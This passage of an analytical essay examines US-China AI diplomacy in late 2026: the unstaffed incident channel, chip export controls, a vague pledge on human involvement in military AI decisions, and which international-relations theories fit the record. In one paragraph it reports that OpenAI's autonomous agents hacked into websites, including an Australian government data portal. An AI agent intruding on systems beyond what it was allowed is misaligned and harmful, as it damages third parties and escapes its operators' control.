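The two sides had confirmed that the dialogue would meet again on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. China's Commerce Ministry can announce such meetings promptly, as it did when it publicised the farm trade talks of 23 and 24 November the day after they ended (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). However, officials may have met without publicity, or the presidents may have decided that their own conversation in Shenzhen was enough.

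There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also had not said what would count as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

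The two countries need such a channel. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how the United States or China would convince the other that a similar intrusion into the other's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

A message saying "this was an accident" would not be enough, because an attacker would send it too. Suppose American officials think an intrusion by Chinese agents is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Beijing would call it an accident in either case, its message leaves the chance of an accident at 50%. If Beijing also sends technical records that an attacker could fake convincingly only one time in five, the chance rises to about 83%. But those records would show the Americans how the Chinese system works, so an effective channel would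 require more of both governments than the announcement suggests.

The two militaries already have more developed arrangements for crisis communication and for encounters at sea and in the air. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai meeting resembles the yearly review under the Incidents at Sea agreement. An AI channel would need similar rules before officials could review compliance.

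### What is planned for Miami

G20 leaders will meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump says Xi will attend and that the two will meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

AI safety does not seem to be high on the agenda. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the summit's main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. Standart's *Преди срещата на Г-20! Кой отива при Тръмп* predicts that the two presidents will bargain over the trade truce at their own meeting. Washington wants faster licences for rare earths and more purchases of American farm goods, while Beijing wants looser restrictions on chips and AI.

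If that is right, Washington may trade away some of its chip restrictions for minerals and soybeans. Those restrictions are among the most valuable things it could offer China in return for a limit on AI development.

### What they refused

Neither government has agreed to slow the development of AI. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi spoke at the Washington summit about keeping AI under human control, a goal that doesn't rule out building it as fast as possible. The restraint that did occur came from companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

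"Refused" may be too strong, since neither government is known to have proposed a mutual limit to the other. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but we do not know what he would have done if Xi had offered to stop first.

Washington has, however, openly refused global rules. At the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that AI had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". China prefers to give the United Nations the main role and treats talks with Washington as an additional route, as its foreign ministry explained in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Each position suits its government, since a country behind in AI loses less from common rules than the leader does.

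On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

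The chip controls are better evidence of concern about relative gains than anything either president said, because the United States loses sales by imposing them. In Grieco's formula, if k, the weight Washington puts on the gap in gains, is 2, a sale worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China is worth 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 to Washington. Washington would therefore block the sale even though both countries would gain from it. On Powell's account, Washington might block the same sale because it fears what China could do with the chips, without objecting to Chinese gains in themselves.

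A concern for relative gains explains the details of the policy less well. American officials still license sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Before the trip, Trump had put off tougher limits, telling reporters, roughly, that "you don't want to insult China just before you get there". Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. These officials faced the same rival and balance of power, but they disagreed about what to do.

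### Scoring the record

The table sorts the joint measures by the four levels of sacrifice.

| Measure | Level | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Talks and channels | Almost nothing | Held once |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Pledge about use | Little, unless a government wanted to automate launches | Both governments confirmed it in writing |
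| AI dialogue, agreed in May 2026 | Talks and channels | Perhaps some information | Met in September. Unclear whether it met in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Talks and channels | Admitting failures, if anyone uses it | Agreed, with no published rules |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Testing methods | Some knowledge of how to examine models | Bessent expected it, but neither side has announced one |
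| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Pledge about use | Depends on the definition of "major" | Reported by Bessent, with no published text |
| Checked limits on development | Verified limits | A great deal | No agreement and no known negotiations |

The prediction that rivals refuse every joint measure fits these agreements poorly. Its defenders could still argue that the agreements changed nothing, which is plausible for some of them. The Lima statement did not change American policy, so on the American side it looks more like harmony than cooperation in Keohane's sense. That argument is harder to make about the incident channel, because neither country could have set it up alone.

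The prediction that rivals accept only what requires little sacrifice fits this record very well. The two governments talked, made promises that nobody can check, and went no further. But this is weak evidence for the prediction, because agreements that require more sacrifice also take longer to negotiate, and only two and a half years have passed since Geneva. Suppose someone thinks the little-sacrifice and balanced-terms versions of realism are equally likely. If a verified AI limit had a 5% chance of existing by now under the little-sacrifice version and a 15% chance under the balanced-terms version, its absence should raise that person's confidence in the little-sacrifice version from 50% to only about 53%.

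The balanced-terms version of the realist argument has not really been tested, because neither government is known to have proposed a balanced, verifiable limit that would require significant sacrifices.

Institutionalists can also explain these vague promises, and they can point to regular meetings between the same officials. But there is little sign yet that the meetings have made further deals easier. If the two countries agreed on a definition of an incident, that would be modest evidence for the institutionalist view.

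Constructivists could point to unusual language in the two governments' lists, where both recall that the countries "were allies in World War II" and promise a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wendt would ask whether the two states now treat each other differently. The chip rule suggests that Washington still treats Chinese computing power as a threat.

### Why a leader might "open it up"

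In September, according to CBS News, Trump said the United States was ahead of China by a year or more and argued that a country in the lead does not "open it up". On its own terms, this is a sensible argument against joint development, because a partner that is behind would learn more than it could teach.

The argument for refusing is less convincing as a general rule. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader may benefit from sharing older discoveries in return for restraint if its rival is close behind. The model supports Trump's refusal if the American lead is large and secure, but if China is closer than he thinks, he may be turning down a deal that would make the United States safer.

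Trump is already willing to let China have some older technology. He suggested in November that American companies might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. This resembles the schedule in Stafford and Trager's pact, except that China would pay money instead of restraining its research. But China may not want the chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. A laggard that doesn't want the leader's old technology has less reason to accept restraint in exchange for it.

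Confidence in the US lead may also have made the talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it gives Trump "more leeway" to approve discussions, though he considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If China narrowed the gap, Chan's view suggests that Trump would feel less free to talk, while Stafford and Trager's model suggests that he would have more reason to offer China something in return for restraint, at least until the gap became very small.

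If the two countries exchange testing practices, what American officials share would show how seriously they take Trump's remark. Handing over only methods that American companies have already published would disclose nothing new. Sharing unpublished methods would be a real concession, because Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the riskier areas for cooperation between rivals.

### Does human control have "nothing to do with competition"?

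Bessent made this claim when asked how the military agreement fitted with the race for AI supremacy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways that would have very different effects. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

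If the agreement covers every military decision, it greatly affects military competition between the two countries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Waiting for a human gives up some of that speed, and the side with better automation would give up more. A drone that had lost contact with its operator could not fire, and a ship's defences might have to wait for an officer while missiles approached.

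If the agreement covers only the launch of major operations, Bessent is nearly right. Governments prepare for a large attack over days or weeks, and no president is likely to want a machine to start one without him. The promise would then require almost nothing, which fits the prediction about little sacrifice. But most of the advantage of speed comes after an operation has begun, when commanders choose thousands of targets, and this version of the agreement would let them automate those choices.

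Even the broad version might change little, depending on what "involved" means. If a system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them, he has six seconds for each, which gives him little control even though he is involved. Neither government has said how much human participation would be enough or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

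A more charitable reading of Bessent's remark is that the promise binds both countries equally and so does not affect which one is ahead. That could well be true of nuclear launches, but it is harder to believe about drones.

In the same interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Officials in Beijing could say the same about a Chinese lead. Bessent's view resembles Acheson's that NATO threatened only aggressors, and Jervis would recognise the security dilemma in both.

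### Structure or leaders

A realist could read this record as vindication. The agreements require little, the rivalry continues, and Washington tightened its chip controls the same week the presidents embraced. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, predicts that future engagement will manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. After Shenzhen, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University similarly told The Straits Times that summits are unlikely to produce any substantive change in relations (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

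But the balance of power changed little between 2024 and 2026. Both countries had nuclear weapons throughout, and the United States led in AI. Yet they fought a trade war in 2025 and then held three summits in seven months, and their officials resumed formal talks on AI, the first since Geneva. The balance of power cannot explain these large changes in policy by itself. An obvious alternative explanation is the two leaders, Trump and Xi. Xi broke with decades of practice to meet Trump at the airport, and Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem.

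But other changes could explain the channel even if the two men did not like each other. AI systems became more capable, and the OpenAI hacks made an accident between the two countries easier to imagine. A realist could say that the shared danger grew until a channel was worth having, whoever was president. China could also threaten to withhold rare earths, which gave Washington a practical reason to keep relations calm.

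The leaders' influence also seems to have been limited. Biden and Xi produced one unverified promise about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi have produced more meetings, a channel and a broader promise, but nothing that either side can verify. Their personal relationship probably helps explain why the talks resumed when they did, but it has not yet led either government to accept a burdensome restriction. The American government added new chip controls despite three friendly summits.

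I suspect that structure explains more of what the two countries have left out of their agreements, and that their leaders explain more of the timing. Neoclassical realists would accept this, but it fits almost any record of modest agreements between rivals, so it should not count for much until it has predicted something.

Republicans did poorly in the November midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. Vaynman's theory suggests that this political uncertainty gives Beijing a reason to put its informal understandings in writing, with light monitoring. The action plan that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up in Shenzhen would be a natural place for the military promise.

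Trump's departure, due in January 2029, would better test whether the incident channel depends on his friendship with Xi. If the next president dislikes Xi, keeps the chip controls and still staffs the channel, the friendship was probably not essential. A lapse would be harder to interpret, because rivals often suspend cooperation that requires little of them just to show displeasure.
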